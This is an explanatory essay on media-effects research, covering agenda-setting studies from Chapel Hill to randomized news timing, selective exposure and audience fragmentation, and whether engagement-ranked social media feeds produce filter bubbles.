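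Five issues can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If voters ranked them at random, one order would match the media's exactly and give a correlation of 1. Four others would differ only by swapping two neighbouring issues, which makes the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) equal to 2 and the correlation 0.9. A study of one town would therefore have a 5 in 120 chance, or about 4%, of finding a correlation of 0.9 or more without any influence from news coverage.

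McCombs and Shaw calculated the correlation from the number of mentions, not from ranks. (A rank correlation over five issues without ties moves in steps of 0.1, so it could never be .967.) Mentions contain more information than ranks, but the two biggest issues largely determine the result. Fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights received almost equal coverage, so how voters ordered those three hardly affects the figure. A correlation of .967 therefore means little more than that voters named foreign policy most often and law and order next, as happens in six of the 120 possible orders.

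Replication is stronger evidence than the size of any one coefficient. According to McCombs, researchers have published more than 300 studies since, and the vast majority of their comparisons give a correlation of .50 or better. With only five issues, 27 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation that high by chance. Chance alone would not produce such correlations in the vast majority of published studies unless a great many failures went unpublished.

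The coefficients still deserve some caution. For a 1995 survey of residents in Pamplona, Spain, McCombs gives a correlation of .90 with the city's leading newspaper across six issues. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, in *Agenda-Setting Research*, give .73 for what appears to be the same survey, perhaps because they used a different type of correlation.

### Other explanations for the match

Even a perfect correlation between the media's priorities and the public's would not show what caused it. Editors want readers, so they may cover what their audience already cares about, in which case the public is setting the media's agenda. Or both may be responding to the same events. In 1968, the Vietnam War could have made foreign policy the top issue for both the media and the public without either affecting the other.

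McCombs and Shaw answered the first objection by arguing that journalists and audiences generally disagree about what is newsworthy, so it would be strange if editors had matched their readers' interests almost perfectly in this one case. They added that five of the nine sources were national and none of the others was based in Chapel Hill. But a national editor who caters to the average American also caters, more or less, to Chapel Hill. Against the second objection, they argued that few voters ever see a presidential candidate in person, and that what people hear from friends mostly comes from the news anyway. This argument is convincing for the details of a campaign but less so for the issues, since a family with a son in the army would have thought Vietnam important without watching CBS.

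The timing does not settle the matter either. McCombs and Shaw analysed coverage up to 6 October, but the interviews began on 18 September, so some voters answered before much of the coverage had appeared.

One way to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of events is to study periods when the two diverged. Funkhouser (1973), in *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s*, concluded that issues did not necessarily deserve prominent coverage at the time they received it. A related article, *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), compared coverage with public opinion and the realities behind the issues, and challenged the assumption that the media give a useful picture of what is going on. Public opinion nonetheless tended to follow coverage. McCombs reports a correlation of .78 between news magazine coverage and Gallup's results over the decade.

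Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, even though the crime rate was falling. As Weaver and colleagues recount, Salma Ghanem found that public concern followed the pattern of crime coverage in Texas newspapers, with a correlation of .70 over two and a half years. The crime rate cannot explain the rise in concern, but politicians' speeches about crime could explain both the concern and the coverage, and only an experiment can rule out every common cause of that kind.

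### Altered newscasts

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder ran two such experiments in New Haven, Connecticut, and reported them in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982). They recruited local residents, mostly in blue-collar and clerical jobs, through newspaper advertisements and paid them $20 each. Twenty-eight people took part in November 1980 and 44 in February 1981.

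Each experiment lasted six days:

1. Participants answered questions about many political topics, including the importance of eight national problems.
2. On the next four days, they watched what the researchers described as a recording of the previous evening's network news. The researchers had in fact edited these recordings, removing some stories and inserting real ones from an archive.
3. A day after the last newscast, participants answered the questions about importance again.

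In the first experiment, one group saw four stories, totalling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defence, and a control group saw none. In the second, three groups each saw repeated stories about a different problem: defence, pollution or inflation. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people evaluate news programmes, and asked them not to watch the national news at home that week.

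Viewers who saw the defence stories came to think defence more important. In the first experiment, it rose from sixth to second among their eight problems, while its place in the control group did not change. The groups' ratings of defence ended about 1.7 points apart on a scale from 4 to 20, after adjusting for their initial ratings. In the second experiment, defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second. Inflation did not move, but participants had already rated it 18.5 out of 20 on average, which left little room to rise.

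Since the researchers chose the stories, neither the viewers' interests nor the week's events can explain these differences. But the groups had only 13 to 15 members each, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions to a newscast rather than individuals. One talkative opponent of military spending could therefore have influenced everyone in a session. In the first experiment, early dropouts also forced the researchers to combine sessions, so the two groups watched at different times of day. The second experiment did not have this problem and produced similar results. Nobody knows how long the effects lasted beyond the first 24 hours.

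Viewers who listed more objections to the stories, such as that a report on toxic waste was overdone, changed their ratings less, and political knowledge was the best predictor of who would object. Remembering more of the stories did not make people more likely to raise their ratings.

### Priming

The same experiments produced early evidence of priming. Participants rated Jimmy Carter's handling of each problem and his overall performance. In the second experiment, the correlation between his defence rating and his overall rating was .88 among people who had watched defence stories and .53 among everyone else. For pollution, the figures were .63 and .42. The first experiment gave a similar result for overall performance but the opposite one for Carter's competence, so the evidence for priming is less consistent than the evidence for agenda-setting.

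Researchers often treat priming as a consequence of agenda-setting. On this account, coverage makes an issue seem more important, so people give it more weight when they judge a president. The inflation group does not fit this account well. Its members thought inflation no more important than before, yet their ratings of Carter's handling of the economy were more closely related to their overall ratings of him (.63) than in the other groups (.39). With only 15 people in the group, that difference could be due to chance. If it was real, it suggests that priming can work by bringing an issue to mind, without changing how important people say it is.

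### Randomly timed news

Laboratory experiments leave out most of what happens to news in ordinary life, where people can ignore an article or a rival story can draw attention away from it. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent almost five years persuading news outlets to let them choose when articles would appear. Forty-eight outlets, most of them small, took part in some way, and 33 joined the main experiments.

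For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. Two to five outlets agreed to cover it together and picked a specific subject within it that would still be worth publishing a few weeks later. In technology policy, for example, the subject might be what Uber drivers think of driverless cars. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly picked one of them for the articles to run. In the other week, the outlets published as usual. The researchers did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, for a total of 70 weeks.

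Choosing the week at random resolves both objections to the Chapel Hill study, because neither readers' interests nor events could have determined which week the articles appeared in.

On the first day after publication, the number of Twitter posts in the whole policy area rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts. The effect was gone by the sixth day. Over the week it added roughly 13,200 posts, which King and colleagues express as 62.7% of an average day's volume. This was a 10.4% increase in the whole week's volume. The number of people posting rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase did not come only from the same people posting more often. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and for users with large and small followings.

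This is a large effect for three small outlets publishing about one article each, but the researchers mostly chose weeks they expected to be quiet, which favoured a large effect. King and colleagues also counted what people posted about, whereas pollsters measure the public agenda by asking what people think is important. A person can post about fracking without thinking it matters more than her rent. Experiments inside feeds have since measured perceived importance directly. The New Haven experiments did too, but only among people who had agreed to sit and watch newscasts.

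King and colleagues also found that the balance of opinion in these posts moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction the articles favoured. The articles may have persuaded people, or people who already agreed with the articles may have been more inclined to post.

### Need for orientation

Some people respond to the media agenda much more than others. McCombs attributes the difference to their need for orientation, which he compares to the unease of arriving in a foreign city without knowing its layout. The need has two components, relevance and uncertainty. People who find a subject irrelevant have little need for orientation, whatever they know about it. Those who find it relevant but feel they already understand it have a moderate need, and check the news for developments. The need is greatest among people who find a subject relevant and feel unsure about it.

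McCombs gives these figures for voters during an election campaign. The correlations compare their priorities with the media's.

| Measure | Low need | Moderate need | High need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who often use the news for political information | 54% | 63% | 74% |
| Correlation with the television agenda | .05 | .41 | .55 |
| Correlation with the newspaper agenda | .29 | .59 | .68 |

People with a greater need for orientation also follow more news, so the higher correlations may partly reflect how much coverage they saw, not only how strongly it affected them. The concept does fit the New Haven experiments, where knowledgeable viewers, who presumably felt less uncertain, tended to argue with the newscasts and changed less.

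Relevance is the more troublesome component. In 1998 American news organisations gave enormous coverage to President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, but the scandal did not set the public agenda. McCombs says that the public rejected it as irrelevant to how well Clinton governed. That may be true, but if researchers infer that an issue is irrelevant because coverage had no effect, no failure can count against the theory. To test it, they would need to ask people about relevance before the coverage begins.

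### Why some issues respond less

Weaver and colleagues report that agenda-setting is strongest for unobtrusive issues, which do not directly touch most people's lives, such as foreign policy and government scandals. People experience obtrusive issues firsthand. The shopper in Chapel Hill would have noticed that eggs cost more whether or not her newspaper put prices on the front page. She would have been less uncertain about food prices than about Vietnam, and so would have had less need of the news to judge how serious the price increases were.

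A second reason is that obtrusive issues often rank high already, so extra coverage cannot raise them much. Either reason could explain why the inflation stories failed in New Haven, since participants bought groceries every week and had also placed inflation near the top of the scale before the first newscast. To separate the two, an experimenter would need an obtrusive problem that people did not yet think important, such as local bus fares in a year when they had barely risen.

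### Attributes of an issue

Coverage of an issue also emphasises some aspects over others. News about food prices, for example, might focus on supermarket profits, farm wages or the weather. Researchers call these aspects attributes. Attribute agenda-setting, also called second-level agenda-setting, occurs when media emphasis on certain attributes makes them more salient to the public.

Much of the evidence concerns politicians. In January 1976, *Newsweek* published sketches of 11 contenders for the Democratic presidential nomination. Researchers compared the traits the sketches emphasised with those New York Democrats mentioned when describing the same men. McCombs reports that the correlation rose from .64 in mid-February to .83 in late March. In the 1994 election for mayor of Taipei, voters' descriptions of the candidates resembled those in two newspapers but not those on television. McCombs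 attributes this to voters' knowledge that the government and the ruling party controlled all three television stations.

McCombs regards framing as a form of attribute agenda-setting, since both concern which aspects of an issue stand out. Scheufele and Tewksbury disagree, arguing that a frame works by connecting ideas rather than by making one easier to recall. Weaver argues that framing and attribute agenda-setting overlap, but that framing also covers moral judgements and reasoning about causes. For example, "Guns deter crime" is an argument about gun control and is hard to describe as an attribute of the issue.

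Attributes can also affect how important the issue itself seems. In Texas, concern about crime followed stories that presented it as a threat to ordinary people (.78) somewhat more closely than crime stories in general (.70). Texans worried more about robberies in broad daylight than about gang fights in New York. In Germany, the tabloid *Bild* increased its coverage of the former East Germany's problems before the 1990 election, but early in the campaign nearly all of these stories were optimistic. People who read more of the paper later thought the problems less important, the opposite of what one would expect from the number of stories.

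## What the two theories predicted as media choice grew

In Chapel Hill in 1968, most news sources covered much the same issues. In *A New Era of Minimal Effects*, Bennett and Iyengar (2008) describe American network television in that period as an "information commons". ABC, CBS and NBC carried similar reports and gave the parties balanced attention, so it made little difference which one a viewer watched. An advertiser in the 1960s could reach 80% of American women with one evening spot on the three networks. Bennett and Iyengar quote an estimate that the same spot would later have had to run on 100 channels to reach that share.

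When a few similar outlets emphasised the same issues, agenda-setting was easy to find because any effect on the public pointed in one direction and showed up in surveys. Selective exposure was hard to find, since partisans could not favour their own side's news if no outlet offered it. Cable television and the web gave partisans real alternatives, and researchers could no longer assume that two people in the same town had seen the same coverage.

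### Six predictions

Researchers had made six predictions about what audiences would do, or what news would do to them:

1. Given a choice, people pick news that agrees with them. Festinger's theory of dissonance implies this, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein expected the internet to encourage it.
2. People with little interest in politics leave the news for entertainment. The political scientist Markus Prior argued this in a 2007 book.
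3. News reinforces opinions more often than it converts people. Lazarsfeld and Klapper held this view of the 1940s and 1950s, and Bennett and Iyengar expected it to become true again.
4. When the news emphasises an issue, people come to think it more important. This is McCombs and Shaw's theory, which Iyengar's altered newscasts supported.
5. Supporters of different parties share roughly one agenda. McCombs and Shaw drew this conclusion from Chapel Hill.
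6. That common agenda weakens as channels multiply. The communication researchers Steven Chaffee and Miriam Metzger forecast a change of this kind in 2001, Sunstein feared it, and McCombs doubted it.

Partisans who choose news they agree with can still share an agenda if the outlets on each side cover the same issues. But if a conservative channel focuses on immigration and a liberal one on climate change, the agenda will split. Selective exposure therefore threatens agenda-setting only if partisan outlets differ in which issues they cover, not just in how they cover them. Viewers who leave the news for another kind of programming, such as a cookery channel, don't hear about any of these issues there.

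### One headline, four logos

Iyengar and Hahn, in *Red Media, Blue Media*, tested whether partisans would choose a story because of its outlet. They ran an online experiment with 1,023 registered voters between 30 March and 16 April 2006, using 383 current stories from MSNBC's news feed. On each of six subjects, participants saw four headlines and clicked the one they wanted to read, or "can't say". For 772 participants, the software paired the headlines at random with the logos of Fox News, CNN, the American public broadcaster NPR and the BBC. The other 251 saw headlines without logos. Because the pairing was random, differences in a story's popularity between the two conditions came from the logos.

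Republicans preferred Fox and chose any given CNN or NPR story only about 10% of the time. Democrats avoided Fox just as strongly, but had no clear favourite among the other three sources. Even for stories about travel and sport, the Fox logo nearly doubled the rate at which Republicans selected a story.

Iyengar and Hahn concluded that the divide was considerably larger for politics, race relations and the Iraq war than for sport, crime and travel. They based this on test statistics, which depend on the precision of an estimate as well as its size. The estimates themselves are much closer together. In their model, each step towards the conservative end of the ideology scale multiplies the odds of choosing Fox over CNN by:

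- e^(0.514 + 0.181) ≈ 2.0 for stories about Iraq
- e^(0.414 + 0.270) ≈ 2.0 for stories about travel

The topics differed more in whether people wanted to read about them at all. The model implies that over half of participants turned down every sports story, while fewer than one in ten turned down every political story. Participants who chose a soft news story were about as partisan in their choice of outlet as those who chose a hard news story.

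Dissonance does not easily explain this result. A story about beach resorts has no political side, so a Republican who prefers Fox's version is not protecting an opinion. Iyengar and Hahn suggest that choosing a favoured outlet becomes a habit that spreads to every subject. Participants may also have trusted one newsroom more than another. If habit or trust explains the preference on travel stories, it probably explains some of the preference on Iraq too, but the experiment cannot show how much.

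It is also unclear whether partisan choice was growing. Bennett and Iyengar compare the result with a study of the 2000 election. Researchers in that study sent voters a CD of speeches and advertisements by George W. Bush and Al Gore and recorded what they opened. Republicans favoured Bush's material, while Democrats showed no preference for Gore's. Bennett and Iyengar read the stronger divide in the later experiment as a sign of rapid change. But people may explore a free CD out of curiosity about both candidates, whereas the later participants had to pick one headline out of four.

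### Partisan sites and everyone else's

Surveys of people's media use point the same way as the experiment, though less sharply. Garrett describes research by Diana Mutz and Paul Martin, who found that people heard fewer opposing views on talk radio than on television news, which was less partisan. People with a choice of newspapers tended to favour the one closer to their own opinions. Natalie Stroud, a communication researcher, found that conservative Republicans were more likely than liberal Democrats to watch Fox, listen to conservative talk radio and read a newspaper that had endorsed Bush.

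People can prefer information that favours their own side without seeing less that favours the other. In a survey of the 2004 election, Garrett found that Americans who got news online had come across more information favouring their own candidate than those who did not, and no less favouring the opponent. This fits Garrett's tracking study, in which people only weakly avoided opposing information.

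Political blogs looked far more divided. Bennett and Iyengar's *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication* cites a study which found that 94% of political blog readers read blogs from only one side. But nearly all blog readers described themselves as very interested in politics, and another study it cites found that political sites received less than 1% of web traffic.

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied ideological segregation across online news. In *Two sides to every story*, a review and set of experiments on balanced news, Brenes Peralta (2017) lists their work among studies in which most people used both media that matched their views and media that didn't.

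The two pictures are easier to reconcile with some arithmetic. Imagine equal numbers of liberals and conservatives who each make nine visits a week to a large general news site and one visit to a partisan blog on their own side. Every blog reader is then completely one-sided in her choice of blogs. Yet the general site's audience is 50% conservative, so the average visit by a conservative is to a site with this share of conservatives in its audience:

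0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%

The figure for liberals is 45%, which leaves a gap of 10 points. Complete segregation would produce a gap of 100. A researcher who studied only blogs would find two separate publics, but counting all visits would show that they mostly read the same thing.

These figures describe whole sites, so they would not show the difference between a conservative and a liberal who visit the same general site but click on different stories there.

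### People who left the news

Choosing between Fox and CNN matters only to people who want news. At their height, the three American evening newscasts had a combined audience of more than 70 million. Bennett and Iyengar think perhaps half of that audience was "inadvertent", meaning people who had the television on while waiting for a comedy, though there are no precise estimates. These viewers learned something about politics, which helped them keep up with more interested citizens.

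Prior argues that with cable, people who prefer entertainment no longer have to sit through the news. They can watch sport or a cookery programme at half past six, while people who love politics can watch news all day. The gap in knowledge between the two groups then grows, even if their interest in politics does not change. The audience for network news fell by more than 30 million between 1968 and 2003. This fits Prior's account, but one cannot tell from the total alone who left or what they watched instead.

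Comparisons between countries suggest that more channels need not have this result. Education strongly predicts political knowledge in the United States but makes little difference in Finland or Denmark, according to research that Bennett and Iyengar cite. In Scandinavia, even commercial broadcasters had public service obligations, and news aired several times a day, so viewers with little interest in politics still came across it. Schools and political culture also differ between these countries, so scheduling may explain only part of the contrast.

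If many people stopped following the news, elections could also become more polarised without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that of 100 voters, 30 are committed to the left, 30 to the right, and 40 are moderates with little interest in politics. If 20 of the moderates stop following the news and stop voting, committed partisans rise from 60% of the electorate to 75%. Nobody in this example has watched a partisan channel, but an observer might still blame such channels for the change.

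According to Brenes Peralta's summary, Prior's later work found that only a small group of partisans had a heavily one-sided news diet. So for most people, the bigger change may have been that they could skip the news altogether. Iyengar and Hahn's experiment could not have detected this, because it let registered voters choose only among news stories.

### The dispute over minimal effects

Bennett and Iyengar predicted from these changes that news would mainly reinforce existing opinions, as Klapper had thought, but for a different reason. In the 1940s, they argued, the media changed few minds because people belonged to churches, unions and parties that filtered what they heard. By the 1980s those groups had weakened while television reached nearly everyone, and researchers found larger effects. Now audiences were dividing themselves by what they chose to watch. If partisans mostly chose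 outlets that agreed with them, and people uninterested in news watched something else, few people would hear a message that could change their minds.

Bennett and Iyengar's main example is the Iraq war. After reports that the Bush administration had been wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the share of Democrats who said that American forces had found none rose by about 30 percentage points. Among Republicans, Iyengar and Hahn report, it rose by less than five between June 2003 and October 2004. This is good evidence that Republicans' opinions resisted the news, but weak evidence that selective exposure was the reason. Bennett and Iyengar describe the contrary information as a tidal wave, and if Republicans saw it and kept their belief anyway, the cause was closer to selective perception.

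R. Lance Holbert, Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in 2010. To judge from Bennett and Iyengar's rejoinder, they made three main objections:

- Persuasion includes forming and strengthening opinions as well as reversing them, so an era of reinforcement is not an era of minimal effects.
- Entertainment can carry political ideas to people who did not choose it for its politics.
- People who seek support for their views do not necessarily avoid the other side.

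On the last point, Garrett's two studies support them, at least for the early web. Bennett and Iyengar answered with the figures on one-sided blog readers, but those readers are a small and unusually committed group. They had a better reply on entertainment, arguing that political jokes in *The Simpsons* may reach people who avoid the news but are too scattered to work like a campaign that repeats one message for weeks.

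The deeper disagreement was about cause and effect. Bennett and Iyengar objected that if people choose news that matches their opinions, a survey finding that Fox viewers are more conservative than CNN viewers does not show that Fox made them so. Reinforcement is also hard to show, because a viewer whose opinions harden over a year of watching Fox might have seen them harden without it, and may have chosen Fox because she was already moving to the right.

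Interviewing the same people more than once lets researchers see whether the viewing or the change in opinion came first. Stroud (2010), in *Polarization and Partisan Selective Exposure*, analysed repeated interviews from the National Annenberg Election Survey and concluded that using like-minded outlets increased polarization, with some evidence that polarization also led people to such outlets. This supports Holbert and his colleagues' view that reinforcement is a real effect. It does not fully answer the objection, since something else, such as a newly political circle of friends, could change a person's viewing first and her opinions later.

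Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used the numbering of cable channels as a better test. People watch a channel more when its position is convenient, and the position of Fox News varied from place to place. Its position was unrelated to the local characteristics that predict viewing and voting. If cable companies had given Fox better positions in places that already liked it, satellite customers in those places would also have watched it more, but they did not. An extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week, caused by its channel position, raised the Republican vote share by an estimated 0.3 points.

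That is a small effect from very little viewing, and it counts against the idea that partisan news only reinforces what its viewers already believe. It does not prove conversion in Klapper's sense, because the Republican share also rises if viewers who already leaned Republican become more likely to vote. But it does distinguish two claims that Bennett and Iyengar tended to treat as one, that self-selection makes effects harder to measure and that it may also make them smaller. They argued convincingly for the first, but the second needed evidence that surveys could not supply.

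### Would a common agenda survive?

Bennett and Iyengar harshly criticized research on agenda-setting, which they thought was proceeding as if audiences had never fragmented. In early 2008, they counted 14 Google Scholar citations of Chaffee and Metzger's article, against 997 for McCombs and Shaw's. Yet they exempted agenda-setting from their own forecast, writing that selective exposure would probably weaken the influence of the tone of news but might do little to the influence of its volume.

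A later result supports this exemption. King, Schneer and White randomized the timing of news articles long after cable and the web had divided the audience, and found that the articles had about the same effect on Democrats' and Republicans' posts. But each experiment promoted one issue in several outlets at once, so it could not show whether the two parties' agendas would stay alike if their outlets promoted different issues.

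Chaffee and Metzger predicted that the direction of influence would change, and that the main problem for agenda-setting research would become "what issues people tell the media they want to think about". Sunstein described the extreme case, a "Daily Me" newspaper containing only what its reader has asked for, and warned that people would "wall themselves off from topics and opinions that they would prefer to avoid". Avoiding opinions is selective exposure, but avoiding topics also limits agenda-setting, because a reader who never sees an issue cannot learn from the news that it matters.

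McCombs answered that adding channels does not in itself create new agendas, because outlets still resemble one another. If a hundred outlets take most of their stories from the same few news agencies and follow their rivals' coverage, a divided audience will still receive much the same list of issues. On this view, the forecasters should have compared the channels' content instead of counting channels.

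Coverage of the 2006 congressional elections shows how hard that comparison can be. In one analysis cited by Iyengar and Hahn, Fox was the only outlet where negative stories about Republicans did not outnumber balanced and positive ones, despite a series of scandals involving Republican politicians. But a count of favourable and unfavourable stories cannot show whether Fox covered the scandals as often as other outlets did but more kindly, or left many of them out. McCombs's argument holds in the first case, because Fox differed in tone, but in the second its viewers had a different agenda.

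The method McCombs and Shaw used in Chapel Hill would not reliably detect a split either. Suppose half the public watches a channel that gives 60% of its coverage to immigration, 30% to prices and 10% to the climate. The other half watches one that gives 60% to the climate, 30% to prices and 10% to immigration. If viewers name issues in the same proportions as their own channel covers them, the totals are:

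| Issue | First channel | Second channel | All coverage | All viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 60% | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| Prices | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Climate | 10% | 60% | 35% | 35% |

The last two columns match exactly, so a researcher who pooled everyone would find a perfect correlation between the media agenda and the public agenda. But the two halves of the public rank the issues in opposite order. To find out whether a common agenda has weakened, researchers have to compare audiences with one another, as McCombs and Shaw did on a small scale with the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate.

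Bennett and Iyengar later proposed a compromise in which a few fiercely contested issues might fill so many channels that nobody could avoid them, while people chose whether to follow the rest. They also noted reports from European colleagues that the older effects persisted where public broadcasters and national newspapers still reached large audiences.

In the same rejoinder, they mentioned recommendation engines that tailor political information to the individual. McCombs's argument does not extend easily to these engines because it concerns how similar outlets are to each other, and two people using the same outlet can receive different lists of issues from a recommendation engine.

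## Does a feed that learns from clicks automate selective exposure?

The American writer Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for what he feared personalised recommendations would create, "a unique universe of information for each of us". The usual argument for expecting filter bubbles has four steps:

1. People prefer content that agrees with them.
2. Their engagement records that preference.
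3. The ranking maximises engagement.
4. So the feed supplies content that agrees with them.

*Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of personalisation. In self-selected personalisation, users choose what they see, as when a voter follows only politicians from her party. In pre-selected personalisation, a website or advertiser chooses for them, often without their knowledge. Selective exposure is self-selected and a filter bubble is pre-selected, though some cases are mixed. Someone who opens Facebook because she knows it ranks her feed has chosen to have her content pre-selected. If the four-step argument is right, the distinction hardly matters, because the feed gives each user roughly what she would have picked anyway. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found little evidence of harm, but few news sites personalised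 their pages at the time.

### Agreement, position and popularity

Laboratory evidence supports Step 1: people made about 1.92 congenial choices for each uncongenial one. But in a feed, a post's position on the screen or the number of likes it shows might matter more than whether the reader agrees with it.

In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) measured all three influences together. They gave 370 Americans four tasks each, on climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. In each task, participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right, then picked one of ten articles about the same event, two from each of the five stances. This produced 1,480 choices. Participants saw each article's headline and a label (left, centre or right) but not the outlet, and the software shuffled the order every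 time. The 166 people who took part in March 2026 saw no like or share counts, while the 204 who took part in September saw randomly assigned counts.

The researchers' model gives each article a utility, a number that stands for its total appeal to a particular reader:

U = α + β(N − r) + γ ln e

Here α is how much readers with that reader's stance favour articles with that article's stance. N is the number of articles and r is the article's position from the top, so with ten articles N − r is 9 for the first and 0 for the last. The number of likes or shares on display is e, and the last term drops out when the counts are hidden. β and γ measure how much position and popularity matter. The probability that the reader clicks on article n is then

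P(n) = exp(Uₙ) / Σ exp(Uₘ)

where the sum runs over every article in the list. This is a conditional logit model. Adding a fixed amount to an article's utility multiplies its odds against any rival by a fixed factor, so the model expresses agreement, position and popularity in the same unit, log-odds.

Stance, position and like counts each improved the model when the researchers pooled the topics, although stance had no clear effect on clicks for immigration articles and position had none for climate change articles. The researchers then fitted the model to some of the September participants and used it to predict the others' clicks. Like counts alone predicted clicks better than either stance or position alone, and a model with all three did best. Articles at the top drew 17.8% of clicks and those at the bottom 7.8%. Articles with the most likes drew 21% and those with the fewest 7.2%.

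Agreement may matter more than these results suggest. The researchers exaggerated the differences between like counts so that participants would notice them. Stance was also harder to use as a predictor, because the model had to make 20 separate estimates for it from 816 clicks, but only one for likes. The labels hid the difference between moderate and extreme articles, so a strongly conservative reader could not pick out the strongly conservative ones. Likes are also not random outside the experiment. If conservatives supply most of the likes on a conservative post, a conservative who chooses posts by their likes may still end up reading her own side.

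An older experiment had suggested that popularity could eliminate partisan choice. *Selective Exposure in the Age of Social Media* (Messing and Westwood, 2012) adapted Iyengar and Hahn's headline experiment to a page that looked like Facebook. The 739 participants chose one of four stories in each of four subjects. Some saw the source (Fox, MSNBC, USA Today or Reuters), some saw how many people had recommended the story, and some saw both. One story in each set had over 10,000 recommendations and the other three had up to 1,000. When Republicans saw only the sources, they picked the Fox story 38% of the time. When they also saw recommendations, they picked it 25% of the time, the same rate as random choice. Democrats' choice of MSNBC fell from 30% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance.

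Messing and Westwood concluded that endorsements outweigh partisan labels, but their regression does not clearly support this. Republicans' extra attraction to Fox fell from 0.56 to 0.30 in log-odds when the page showed both cues. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.24, so the fall could be due to chance. With both cues, the effect of the Fox label on Republicans (0.30) was about the same size as the effect of a strong endorsement on everyone (0.32). Only the endorsement effect was statistically significant, probably because the researchers could estimate it from the whole sample. In a second, more realistic experiment, 141 students browsed 80 stories and opened 14.1% of those with an endorsement and 12.9% of the rest. The students did not favour their own side's outlets, so this experiment could not test whether endorsements reduce that preference.

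Awobamise and Jarrar (2019), in *Social Media Endorsement and Selective Exposure*, got a similar result in Nigeria, where likes and recommendations reduced partisan selectivity. Likes seem to influence only what people choose to open. Arceneaux (2025), in *Popularity or Partisanship*, found that neither teenagers nor adults thought tweets with more signs of popularity were more credible, and that such tweets did not change their opinions on policy.

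### How many places is agreement worth?

The following calculation estimates how far above a congenial article a feed must place an uncongenial one for readers to be equally likely to click on either. It is only an illustration, because it combines results from dissimilar studies, the new experiment with ten-article lists and the older laboratory studies behind the 1.92 figure.

- Position: ln(17.8 / 7.8) ≈ 0.83. Spread over the nine steps from bottom to top, this is about 0.09 per place.
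- Agreement: ln(1.92) ≈ 0.65.
- Exchange rate: 0.65 / 0.09 ≈ 7 places.

On these figures, an uncongenial article in second place would draw about as many clicks as a congenial one in ninth. The gap between the most and the fewest likes has a larger effect than either, at ln(21 / 7.2) ≈ 1.07, equivalent to about 12 places.

An earlier experiment on the same platform allows a check using data from a single study. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) estimated that each step up the list multiplied an article's chance of a click by 1.09, or 0.086 in log-odds. Readers with extreme views chose articles of their own stance about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict. With five stances, that is about 30% of their clicks, leaving an average of 17.5% for each of the others. The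 preference is therefore ln(30 / 17.5) ≈ 0.54, equivalent to moving an article up about six places. Readers in the centre chose their own stance twice as often as chance would predict, equivalent to about 11 places, which is more than the list contains.

So within a short list, agreement can offset most of the effect of position. But the formula covers only the articles on the list, and a post that the feed leaves out has no chance of a click, however agreeable it is. Leaving posts out matters more if people will read opposing views when they see them, and they seem willing to. In a Facebook field experiment described in *Social Media and Polarization*, Levy offered participants randomly chosen outlets to follow, and posts from those outlets then appeared more often in their feeds. Participants then visited the outlets' websites, even when the outlets did not share their politics.

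### Reactions that are not approval

People's stated preferences are what they say they want, and their revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want. Step 2 assumes that engagement reveals a preference for agreement.

A feed that learns from clicks sometimes automates selective exposure. D'Amico and Tabellini studied partisans' activity on social media during the 2016 American election. After the leak of a recording in which Donald Trump made lewd comments about women, the political share of his supporters' activity fell by 17.5% compared with independents, while that of Clinton supporters rose by 15.3%. For almost a week, partisans shifted towards baseball and financial news. A model trained on that week's clicks would have correctly learned that Trump supporters did not want to read about the recording.

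But people also react to things that anger them. Mochon's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content* describes field studies that showed paid political posts to more than half a million Americans on Facebook. Conservatives, for example, were more likely to engage with a post supporting gun control than with one opposing it. People did not foresee that outrage would have this effect. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* (2024) reports that the research also covered Twitter and online experiments, and that the researchers named the pattern the "confrontation effect". This need not contradict the 2016 result, because a post for the opposing cause is easier to answer than a scandal about one's own candidate.

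One response is that a platform can tell these reactions apart, since a like usually means approval and a reply often doesn't. Evidence from X supports this. In *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of an election period, replies to the other party's posts were slightly but significantly more toxic than replies within a party. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) compared the values people said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts they reacted to. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings of values were identical.

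| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The correlations for replies are uncertain. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement and only 961 reactions had value labels, so the correlations probably rest on about 65 replies. Still, the order makes sense, because reposting a message, unlike replying to it, endorses it.

### What people say they want

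In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tested whether ranking posts by engagement produces the feed people would choose deliberately. The participants, Americans aged 18 to 24, first spent a minute scrolling through eight posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They reacted to unreliable sources about as much as to reliable ones, but gave significantly more coins to the reliable ones.

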